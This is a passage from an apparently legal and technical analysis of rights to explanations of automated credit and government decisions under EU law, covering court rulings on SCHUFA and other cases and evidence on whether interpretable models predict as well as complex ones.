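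If the court had accepted that argument, people like OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. The lender made the decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA knew but officially hadn't made a decision. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary on the German cases described below, compares this to a game of ping-pong, with the bank and the credit bureau each sending the customer to the other.

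On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The bureau then owes the person the information that Article 15 requires. Having an employee sign the refusal doesn't change this if the employee nearly always follows the score. The judge in the Houston teachers' case said something similar about ratings.

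The Court of Justice of the European Union did not say in 2023 how much the credit bureau has to explain. According to a paper from Germany's parliament, people often cannot tell which data and weights a score depends on.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The second case began when a phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. The company relied on an automated credit check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal puzzling.

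CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic of its assessment. The bureau went to court, arguing that it had to protect a trade secret. In 2019 a federal court found that the bureau had broken the GDPR by not giving CK "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) also reports this finding. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused, saying the bureau had already told her enough, although the bureau had added nothing since the judgment.

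CK challenged that refusal before Vienna's administrative court. The bureau's explanation suggested that she was a very good credit risk, yet she had been denied a ten-euro contract because of its credit check. Either the explanation or the credit check had to be wrong, and CK could not tell which. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether she could demand the information needed to verify the explanation, such as the formula, the value the bureau had assigned to her for each factor, and anonymised results for other people.

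On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU derived a right to an explanation from the purpose of Article 15. A person has to understand an automated decision before they can contest it, so the explanation must enable them to do both, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

The judges then ruled that the bureau could not simply send CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation. The GDPR requires information to be concise and easy to understand, and most people would learn nothing from either document, even though both would be complete. The bureau instead had to describe the "procedure and principles" it had actually applied, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU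 court says* (2025) quotes the same phrase. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss summary, describes the ruling as requiring the company to explain the algorithm without having to disclose it.

The court also held that the complexity of the operations does not relieve the company of its duty to explain. It suggested that the company could, for example, tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. An analyst can produce this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, without tracing the model's weights.

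CK was entitled to know how the bureau had used her data, so the European duty goes further than the American one, which requires only the principal reasons for a decision. Neither law requires disclosing the full mechanism, and the CJEU considered a printout of it a poor explanation even where one exists.

### Who sees the secret

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was secrecy. Austria's data protection act supported it by generally ruling out access that would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country may not settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance for every case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

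The Houston judge held that the teachers themselves needed a way to test their scores. Under this procedure, by contrast, CK may get only a plain account of how the bureau used her data, while a judge or official examines the protected material and checks whether the account is true. This protects the company better, but the quality of the check depends on the time and expertise of whoever does it.

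The company first has to make its secrecy claim to somebody who can inspect the evidence. If it merely tells the customer that the method is confidential, nobody weighs that claim against the customer's right to an explanation.

### SCHUFA before Germany's highest civil court

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest court for civil cases, applied both rulings to SCHUFA. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) quotes from the four written judgments (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25), whose legal reasoning is almost identical. The facts of the first case illustrate the problem.

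In October 2023 a man received a letter from SCHUFA with a table of every score it had sent to its customers about him in the previous twelve months. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a German lawyer's account of the case, reports that the table gave a rating level for each score, a probability that the man would meet his obligations, and a risk grade between "++" and "--" for each type of data, such as past payment problems, recent credit activity and the length of his credit history. The letter also gave a "base score" of 20.22 percent. The probabilities for enquiries from the same bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, and the letter did not explain why.

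The man had many numbers but could not tell what had produced them. According to Rijo, SCHUFA calculates a probability for a particular purpose by matching a person's data with groups of people who had similar data in the past. The two sides disagreed about how much each data type contributes. Schebitz (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that the four claimants wanted to understand SCHUFA's method and also asked it to pay their legal costs from before the lawsuits.

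A regional court in Chemnitz rejected the man's request for an explanation. The appeal court in Dresden partly reversed that decision in October 2025. It ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that influenced his score "most strongly" and to explain how informative the score was. It did not require SCHUFA to reveal the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed.

SCHUFA won all four appeals. The BGH set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against the company and sent the cases back (n-tv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). Hesse notes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) that SCHUFA doesn't have to provide anything more for now. The court's reasoning is much less favourable to the company than the result.

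#### What each side has to prove

The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the man. The BGH disagreed. It held that producing the score is an automated decision, but that the duty to explain it arises only if the score significantly affects the person, meaning that another company relied heavily on it when deciding about a contract. The person has to prove this.

That is difficult because a rejected customer cannot see how the bank made its decision. Other German courts had made it harder still. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), OLG München held that a claim against a credit bureau fails unless the person sets out a decision that depended heavily on the score. OLG Bamberg added in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) that creating or passing on a score is not enough.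 Some judges had also declined to make the bureau supply the missing facts, because it could not see how the bank made its decision either.

The BGH still requires the score to have been decisive, but it made this easier to prove. EU law requires that people be able to use their rights in practice, and they couldn't use this one if the connection were impossible to prove. A claimant now has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliated one, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that.

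Suppose the loan applicant lives in Germany. A letter from SCHUFA shows that it sent her bank a score on 3 March, and the bank's letter of refusal is dated 5 March. These two letters meet her burden. SCHUFA could respond with evidence that the bank refused her for another reason, such as the recent loss of her job. It could not rely on the fact that German banking law obliges banks to assess borrowers themselves. According to Pfitzer, the BGH replied that this obligation does not show how much weight banks give the score in practice.

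Hubrig calls this the lightning and thunder rule and writes that it reverses the burden of proof. Pfitzer gives a narrower account, in which the burden stays with the claimant and SCHUFA only has to undermine the presumption, not prove the opposite. The rule is still a large change from the approach of the six appeal courts that the BGH criticised by name, including those in Berlin, Munich and Stuttgart.

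#### What SCHUFA would have to explain

If the Dresden court finds that a score was decisive, the 2023 letter was insufficient. SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria it uses to assign grades such as "++" and how it weights the types of data. It would also have to explain obvious discrepancies, such as widely differing scores for the same person. This last requirement is useful because it addresses what confuses the reader. A standard letter could describe the method correctly without explaining to the man how one bank had received scores of both 2.13 and 22.43 percent.

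SCHUFA argued that explanations of this kind would expose its trade secrets. It had reason to expect success, because in 2014 the BGH had treated the score formula, the weights and the choice of comparison groups as protected (Blasek, 2025). That ruling applied pre-GDPR German data protection law. In 2026 the judges followed the CJEU and rejected the general objection. SCHUFA can still ask a court to protect particular information, but it cannot refuse to explain by calling the whole method a secret.

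Blasek's presentation also shows that the dispute had little to do with complexity. SCHUFA told people that it used recognised statistical methods such as logistic regression, but not which information it used or how much each piece counted. In its usual form, logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. With a moderate number of inputs, a clerk could follow the calculation on paper. SCHUFA withheld the weights because it considered them valuable.

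The BGH also set limits by rejecting two of the Dresden court's phrases as too vague to enforce: the criteria that influence a score "most strongly" and the score's informative value. Under an order to disclose the strongest criteria, SCHUFA wouldn't know whether to list three or thirty. American law avoids this problem for credit scores by fixing the number of criteria to disclose. The claimants can now redraft their requests.

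According to Pfitzer, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that the GDPR gives people no right to learn how scientifically sound a scoring model is. A person can thus find out how the credit agency SCHUFA calculated a 22 percent probability that they will pay their debts, but not whether people with that score actually pay 22 percent of the time. Similarly, the Houston teachers could demand a check of the calculation but not of the method.

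#### Whether the right comes too late

SCHUFA presented the judgments as a success. Many observers thought the cases mattered little because they concerned letters from 2023 and an old model, which SCHUFA began replacing on 17 March 2026 with a score based on twelve published criteria, according to BIIA.

Hubrig objects that the BGH has turned a right to information into a remedy for damage already done. Someone who wants to understand their score before looking for a flat has no right to learn the weights until a landlord or bank rejects them. For example, SCHUFA says it calculates its base score only to inform the person it describes and never sends it to anyone else. If this is true, no company can have relied on the base score, and SCHUFA need not explain the score that people are most likely to look up.

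The court's reading has support in the text, since Article 15 links the information about logic to the automated decisions described in Article 22. But the article requires this information "at least in those cases", so the duty could be wider. Hubrig goes too far in writing that the judgments rule out preventive control, because data protection authorities can investigate a scoring system before a customer is rejected. Individuals are in a weaker position, since they cannot correct a misleading entry in time if they don't know that it matters.

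### A fine in Berlin

A data protection authority can act more quickly than the courts did for CK. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 over a credit card application. The customer had entered his income, job and personal circumstances in an online form, and the bank's algorithm rejected him at once. He doubted the result because he had a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score.

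When he asked for reasons, the bank sent general information about its scoring procedure but would not tell him why it considered him a poor risk, so he could not work out which entry to dispute. The commissioner found that the bank should have named the data and factors behind the decision and the criteria for rejecting him. The bank admitted the breach and had already changed some procedures, which reduced the fine.

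The commissioner described a bank that did not explain its algorithm, though people sometimes cite the case as one in which the bank was unable to. The algorithm applied criteria and rules that the bank had defined in advance, so someone there could probably have explained it by looking them up.

### Public bodies in France, the Netherlands and Spain

Governments must justify their decisions to citizens in ways that companies do not, and three national courts have held governments to stricter rules on algorithms. France's Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, addressed unexplainable systems most directly.

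A 2018 bill allowed French authorities to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators objected that officials would lose control of systems that learn, because the rules would change without anyone's approval. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Constitutional Council upheld the bill with conditions. An authority must understand and control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm processed their case. The Council therefore held that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

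This still allows machine learning. An agency could train a model on past cases, freeze the weights, then test and approve it, and the model would no longer revise anything. But the duty to explain would still apply, and approving the weights does not make them intelligible. The Council also stated that an authority may not use an algorithm as the only basis for a decision if it cannot disclose the algorithm's main principles without harming a protected interest, such as national security. Neither rule applies when an official considers the output along with other evidence.

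In the Dutch case, secrecy made it impossible to tell whether the system was complex. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined records from several public bodies, including data on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts, and flagged people for possible fraud investigation. The government did not publish the risk model or the indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It also had no general duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

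Civil rights groups, suing with two well-known writers, said that SyRI used deep learning and data mining to build profiles. The government replied that it only compared existing records, using a fairly simple decision tree. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague wrote that it could not establish who was right because the government had not given it the model. The judges noted that the law allowed more advanced methods in any case.

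The judges held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. They accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law offered too little transparency for anyone to verify that the intrusion was proportionate. They also worried that the government had used SyRI only in poorer districts, where it could reinforce prejudice without anyone being able to check. The government did not appeal. It had claimed that the system was simple, but the claim failed because nobody outside could test it, and a claim that a system is too complex to explain can fail for the same reason.

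In Spain, the dispute was about the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that the program rejected people who met the legal conditions, including some widowed pensioners. Civio asked for the code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and the risk of attacks on its computers, and two courts agreed.

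In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned those rulings and ordered the government to give Civio access. It recognised a principle of algorithmic transparency for software that determines people's rights, and held that copyright and general security concerns did not justify withholding the code completely. BOSCO applies fixed legal criteria, so a programmer can compare the code with the law line by line and find the mistake. The code of a machine learning system would reveal less, because it mostly describes how to multiply inputs by weights. An applicant would also need the weights, the training data and probably a way to run the model.

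### New statutes

Since 2023 the EU has passed three laws that add to the GDPR. They differ in what has to go wrong before a person can rely on them, and two start to apply in late 2026.

| Law | What the person can obtain | Condition | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An explanation from whoever made the automated decision, including some credit bureaus | The decision was solely automated and had a serious effect | 25 May 2018 |
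| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation from the operator | The decision drew on a high-risk AI system and had a serious effect | 2 August 2026, with doubts |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An explanation and a human review from the lender | The credit check involved automated processing of personal data | 20 November 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive, Article 10 | A presumption against the manufacturer in a claim for damages | A product probably caused injury or damage | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |

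The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 is the most useful of these for an ordinary borrower. If a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the lender must, on request, give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also state their view and ask for a review. The duty applies even when the check is only partly automated, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The borrower doesn't need to prove how much the score mattered. However, directives take effect through national laws, and this one excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000. Hubrig notes that Germany's new provision on scoring came into force on 20 November 2026, the same day the directive's rules began to apply.

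Article 86 of the AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers more kinds of decision. It applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring, public benefits and parts of policing. A person seriously affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask the operator for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This wording may require less than the CJEU did. A bank could describe the system's role by saying that the score decides all applications below a certain threshold, without saying what produced this applicant's score. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so it matters most when a human made the final decision and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply.

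It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet. The Act set a starting date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The Commission's proposal delays the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets the duties of vendors and operators, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since August 2026, but an operator can object that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies.

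The delay also covers Article 13, which obliges vendors to design high-risk systems so that operators can interpret the output. Until it applies, an operator may have to explain a decision made with a system whose vendor had no duty under the Act to make its output interpretable.

#### Complexity as evidence against the manufacturer

The Product Liability Directive of 2024 changes who loses a case when there is no explanation, though it doesn't entitle anyone to one. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect even if nobody was careless. Normally the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

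Suppose an insulin pump uses an AI system to set the dose, and a patient falls into a coma after an overdose. If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the pump was defective. If it discloses everything and her experts still cannot establish what went wrong, Article 10(4) requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. According to the preamble, she does not have to explain the AI system's characteristics to show that proof is too difficult.

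A manufacturer who tells the court that the system is too complex to explain would thus supply half of the patient's argument, but she would still need the other half. Records showing that the pump delivered five times her usual dose while her blood sugar was normal would probably be enough. The coma alone might not be, since diabetics fall into comas for other reasons. The manufacturer can also rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that somebody entered the wrong body weight.

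The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. A refused loan is not covered, nor is discrimination or financial loss alone. The Commission had proposed a second directive to ease the burden of proof in claims based on fault, which might have helped some people harmed in these ways, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Models that their operators cannot explain

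None of the European courts considered a model that experts had failed to explain despite having full access to it. Dun & Bradstreet and SCHUFA cited secrecy, the Dutch government said its system was simple, and BOSCO follows written rules. The CJEU said clearly that complexity does not remove the duty to explain, but this principle has not been tested on a model that experts cannot explain, where it would matter most.

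An operator in that situation could argue that the law cannot demand the impossible. The likely reply, which the American consumer agency gave in its withdrawn circular, is that nobody forced the operator to use this model for this purpose. The GDPR supports that reply because it requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. On this reading, an operator may not use a model it cannot explain for decisions that require an explanation. The French Constitutional Council came close to saying so for public authorities, but the CJEU has not said so for companies. A national court could choose a milder consequence, such as damages for the missing explanation or a human review of the decision.

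Courts will more often see cases in which the operator offers an approximate explanation. A lender with an uninterpretable model can use a post-hoc explanation to state that missed payments and a short credit history were decisive. The CJEU requires an account of the principles "actually applied", so a merely plausible one would not be enough. But the ruling, like the American circular, set no minimum accuracy. Experiments are needed to determine whether current methods meet the legal standard.

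It is hard to describe how different data would have changed the result, as the CJEU suggests, when a language model has read an applicant's covering letter. The lender might instead ask the model to explain its answer and forward the reply. The reply would be concise and easy to understand, as the GDPR requires, but the applicant could not tell whether it was true. A court could appoint an expert to check, as with any disputed explanation, but the expert would need a reliable way to find out what had produced the model's answer.

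## Whether simpler models do as well on the same data

An operator that cannot explain its model could replace it with one it can explain, such as a points table. The usual objection is that the points table would make more mistakes. An analyst can check this for any kind of decision by building the simpler model and comparing the two. If the points table predicts just as well, the operator chose a complex model that it didn't need for accuracy.

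### How the comparison works

Suppose the bank has records of 50,000 past loans, including which ones defaulted. An analyst fits both models to 40,000 of these loans, then has each model predict which of the 10,000 held-out loans defaulted. The test uses held-out loans because a flexible model can partly memorise the loans it was fitted to, so its error rate on those would be lower than on new applicants. For a fair comparison, both models must predict the same outcome from the same data, and the analyst must work as hard on the simple model as on the complex one.

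The share of correct predictions can be misleading. If 5 percent of borrowers default, a model that predicts that everyone will repay is right 95 percent of the time. Lenders therefore often measure how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, which they call selectivity or discriminatory power. A common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

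A small lead in accuracy may be luck. If a model is right about 67 percent of 1,000 held-out cases, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so another 1,000 cases could easily have given 65 or 69 percent. Testing both models on the same people reduces this uncertainty, but a half-point lead on a sample this size is still weak evidence. The bank also has no outcomes for the applicants it refused, so the comparison can't show which model would have been more accurate for them.

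### Predicting who will reoffend

The best-known comparison is with COMPAS, the risk score in the *Loomis* case whose weighting was secret. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared how often COMPAS and their own models correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They used records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, collected by the news organisation ProPublica. They fitted their models to 80 percent of the records, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over many random splits.

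| Method | Inputs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | The vendor's questionnaire and criminal records | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression | Seven facts, including age, sex and criminal history | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | Age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |
| Support vector machine, a more flexible method | The same seven facts | 65.2% |

About 45 percent of the defendants in these records reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 55 percent of the time. All four methods were 10 to 12 percentage points more accurate than that. The two-input model's small lead over COMPAS matters less than the failure of both COMPAS and the more flexible method to beat it.

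Dressel and Farid also paid people online to read short descriptions of defendants and make the same prediction. Twenty people judged each of 1,000 defendants, and their majority verdict was right 67 percent of the time, against 65.2 percent for COMPAS on the same defendants. The human result has held up less well than the statistical one. Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and found that people did worse than algorithms when they weren't told after each case whether they had been right, which judges rarely are.

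The vendor objected to the claim that COMPAS used 137 inputs, saying that its risk score used only six and that the others served different purposes. This narrows the contrast with a two-input model, but it also makes the score harder to call too complex to explain. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found an error in ProPublica's data, which kept some reoffenders in the sample for longer than other defendants and so raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 percent. All the methods were tested on the same records, so the error affects their absolute accuracy more than the comparison between them.

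A points table still requires some arithmetic. Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues developed a program called CORELS that looks for a short list of rules instead. From the Broward County records it produced the following list, which predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant is:

- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

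For everyone else it predicts no arrest. In the team's tests, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

CORELS gives each candidate list a score equal to its error rate plus a fixed penalty for every rule. With a penalty of 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than one case in a hundred. With 100 possible conditions, there are almost a million ordered lists of three, and many more of other lengths. The program avoids checking most of them by calculating the lowest score that any list with a given beginning could achieve. If that is higher than a score it has already found, it discards every list with that beginning. It can therefore prove that no better list exists for the given conditions, penalty and past cases. The proof does not cover future defendants, so the list's accuracy still has to be tested on held-out cases.

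### Family outcomes and home loans

COMPAS may simply be a poor product. The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether anybody could do better than a simple model with far more data. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results in 2020 in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave research teams up to 12,942 variables about 4,242 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and how much material hardship it faced. The organisers kept the outcomes for the held-out families secret.

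They scored the 160 valid submissions by R², the fraction by which a model reduces squared error compared with predicting the average for every family. The best models reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a benchmark regression with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the method, and nearly every model made poor predictions for the same children.

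The Fragile Families sample was small for methods that learn complicated patterns. In 2023 Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a system similar to a language model on Danish registers covering millions of people, and it predicted early death better than the simpler models they tried. The Fragile Families result is therefore strong evidence about surveys of a few thousand families, but weaker evidence about large administrative databases.

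A credit example is closer to the applicant's case. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, and several universities ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. They released anonymised data on about 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes. Entrants used 23 inputs to predict whether a borrower would be at least 90 days late with a payment within two years. The organisers asked them to build a complex model and then explain it.

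A Duke University team that included Rudin decided that the complex model was unnecessary. The team sorted the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and recent credit enquiries, gave each group its own small points table, and combined the ten results. The model was right about 74 percent of the time, roughly as often as the neural networks and other complex models the team tried. IBM researchers won the challenge with a method that produces short rules.

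One of the most useful of the 23 inputs was an "external risk estimate", which itself summarized other risk information. Fully explaining a simple rule such as "approve if the external estimate is above 75" therefore requires explaining the estimate too. Before accepting a simpler model, an analyst should check whether any of its inputs is the output of another model.

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), Rudin argued that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on carefully prepared data with meaningful named inputs, such as age or number of missed payments, so choosing an interpretable model usually doesn't sacrifice accuracy. Companies still have a reason to prefer complex models, because customers won't pay for a score they can work out by hand.

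Rudin proposed that nobody should use an uninterpretable model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require anyone introducing an uninterpretable model to report how accurate interpretable ones were on the same task. Under either rule, a bank that said its model was too complex to explain would also have to show how the model's accuracy compared with that of interpretable ones.

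#### Why a simple model is often among the best

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr developed the idea in *On the existence of simpler machine learning models* (2022). They start with all the models of some type, find the lowest error rate among them, and choose a tolerance. Every model within that tolerance belongs to the Rashomon set. In symbols, if L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model and ε is the tolerance, the set contains every f for which

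L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε.

If the lowest error is 20 percent and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of up to 21 percent. A large set is likely to contain a simple model. If every complex model has a simple one that makes almost the same predictions, a large enough set must include at least one of these simple models.

Noise in the data makes the set larger. Suppose a complex model captures the true pattern in repayment perfectly, while a simple rule gets the pattern wrong for 5 percent of borrowers. If the pattern decided everything, their error rates would be 0 and 5 percent. Now suppose that unforeseeable events, such as losing a job or receiving an inheritance, reverse the outcome for a random 30 percent of borrowers. The complex model is then wrong about those 30 percent. The simple rule is wrong about 30 percent of the borrowers whose pattern it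 had right and 70 percent of the others:

0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.32.

The gap has shrunk from five points to two, although neither model has changed. The simple rule would now fall within a two-point tolerance. Real events are less evenly distributed than those in this example, but the same mechanism probably helps explain why simple models did so well at predicting crime and family hardship.

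#### When the argument fails

The mechanism depends on noise, so when the inputs almost completely determine the answer, the simple rule in the example keeps its five-point disadvantage. The mechanism also requires simple models to be close to the good complex ones, which they are not if the pattern consists of thousands of interactions.

A small gap in accuracy can also matter. A difference of two percentage points means 2,000 more wrong decisions per 100,000 loans, which lenders and borrowers may reasonably care about. Whether an explanation is worth the extra errors depends on how much harm they do and whether people can get them corrected. Rudin's strict rule doesn't cover this case because it applies only when performance is equal.

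Finding a good simple model can take more computing time than fitting a complex one, and preparing the inputs takes knowledge of the subject. One analyst's failure to find a good simple model is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Much of the evidence that simple models do as well comes from Rudin's group, which had the skill and motivation to make them work. Dressel and Farid's results and the Fragile Families Challenge are useful partly because they came from other researchers.

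Models with similar accuracy can also give the same person different predictions. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun, again using ProPublica's records, found a model that was only one percentage point less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for more than 17 percent of the people. Replacing a complex model with an equally accurate simple one can therefore change the outcome for many applicants.

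### Images, language and large tables

Complex models clearly outperform simpler ones on photographs, sound and text. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed. A neural network failed on 15.3 percent of the photographs, while the next best entry, which used features designed by researchers, failed on 26.2 percent. Within three years, larger networks had reduced the failure rate to below 4 percent.

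A points table is no use for recognizing what a picture shows, because its inputs would be the brightness values of individual pixels, and moving the camera slightly changes nearly all of them without changing what the picture shows. Text is difficult for a similar reason. A table that gives points for each word cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", and adding points for every possible word order would make the table impossible to read. No points table or list of rules comes close to a modern language model at translating, answering questions or writing computer code.

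Researchers have built image systems that people can follow in part. *This Looks Like That* (2019), by Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues, describes one that identifies a bird by pointing to parts of the photograph that resemble parts of known examples, such as the head of a particular species. It was nearly as accurate as comparable ordinary networks. But a neural network still determines what counts as a resemblance, and a person cannot follow that step.

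The dispute is about tables of named inputs, which most lenders and benefits agencies use. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven complex methods with seven kinds of additive model on 20 datasets. An additive model uses a separate curve to assign points to each input, such as a person's income, and then adds up the points. After 68,500 training runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

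TabArena, a benchmark that Nick Erickson and colleagues launched in 2025, is less favourable to simpler models. Across its 51 datasets, the explainable boosting machine, one of the strongest additive models, ranked below the best neural networks and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. However, rankings can exaggerate small differences, because a model that loses by a tiny margin on every dataset ends up far down the list. The two results are compatible if complex models usually win, but often by a small margin.

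Complex models also keep improving. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables before it was used on real ones. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed in seconds a combination of strong conventional methods that had been tuned for four hours. Simple models used to be hardest to beat on small tables, so a comparison from 2018 would have to be repeated with current methods to show that complexity gains nothing today.

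*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) compares interpretable models with a more complex one on data from Lending Club, an American online lender. The researchers first trained a boosted-tree model and calculated which inputs mattered most to its predictions. They then fitted interpretable models to only ten inputs, a reduction of 88.5 percent, and these performed comparably to the boosted trees. The complex model helped find the simple one, but the lender would not need to use it on applicants.

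Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) report in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* that simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees remain widespread among lenders because regulators want credit models they can audit. A lender that calls its model too complex to explain may therefore have competitors that use simpler ones, but concluding that those competitors lose nothing by it would require comparing default rates.

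### SCHUFA's points table

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a score based on a points table. The bureau holds data on about 68 million people, so the change is an imperfect natural experiment.

The old system produced six scores for different industries. According to Blasek, together they drew on more than 250 criteria, over 100 of which were partly hard to explain. The often-quoted drop from 250 criteria to twelve therefore overstates the change for any single score. SCHUFA names logistic regression and boosted trees as its methods. According to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, its chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, said before the launch that the new score would keep logistic regression and avoid complex AI because AI would make the score harder to explain.

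According to SCHUFA, the new score runs from 100 to 999, and people can calculate their own by adding up the points for twelve criteria. Huertas gives the points for payment problems in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Someone without any gets 264 points. Someone who has just settled an overdue debt gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. The settled debt therefore lowers the score by 164 points at first and by 112 two years later. If the debt is unsettled, SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score.

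To make this possible, SCHUFA removed most of the interactions between criteria. Applying for a credit card used to affect up to six factors at once, heise online reports, and the plan was to reduce this to two or three. The designers also preferred criteria where a higher value always means more risk. Under the old statistics, a person's first five bank contracts made little difference but the sixth lowered the score, and sudden jumps like this make a model hard to follow.

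#### What the change did to accuracy

SCHUFA has given no figure to support its statements about the new score's accuracy. According to Huertas, it says the score predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirm this. It would be useful to have the AUCs of the old and new scores for the same people over the same period.

A SCHUFA manager's comments before the launch suggest that making the score simpler reduced its selectivity. The old scores relied on data from 2014. André Muhle, who heads the department for decision strategies, told reporters that accounting for newer developments, such as online comparison sites and small loans, "would have already led to a significant improvement", according to heise online. Dropping criteria that were hard to explain then lowered selectivity again, and the company expected it to end up at about the old level.

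If Muhle was right, the new score is about as good as the one it replaced but worse than a complex score built from the same new data would have been. The fair test described earlier would compare the new score with that complex one, but SCHUFA has published no such comparison. Even a published comparison of the old and new scores would not isolate the effect of simplification, because SCHUFA changed other things at the same time. For example, it says that credit enquiries now make up about 20 percent of the score, compared with 40 percent of the old bank score.

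SCHUFA has published how many people changed class. According to Huertas, 83 percent stayed in the same class, 9 percent moved up and 8 percent moved down. These figures measure how often the two scores agree, not which was right more often. If the percentages apply to everyone on file, more than 11 million people are in a different class because the method changed.

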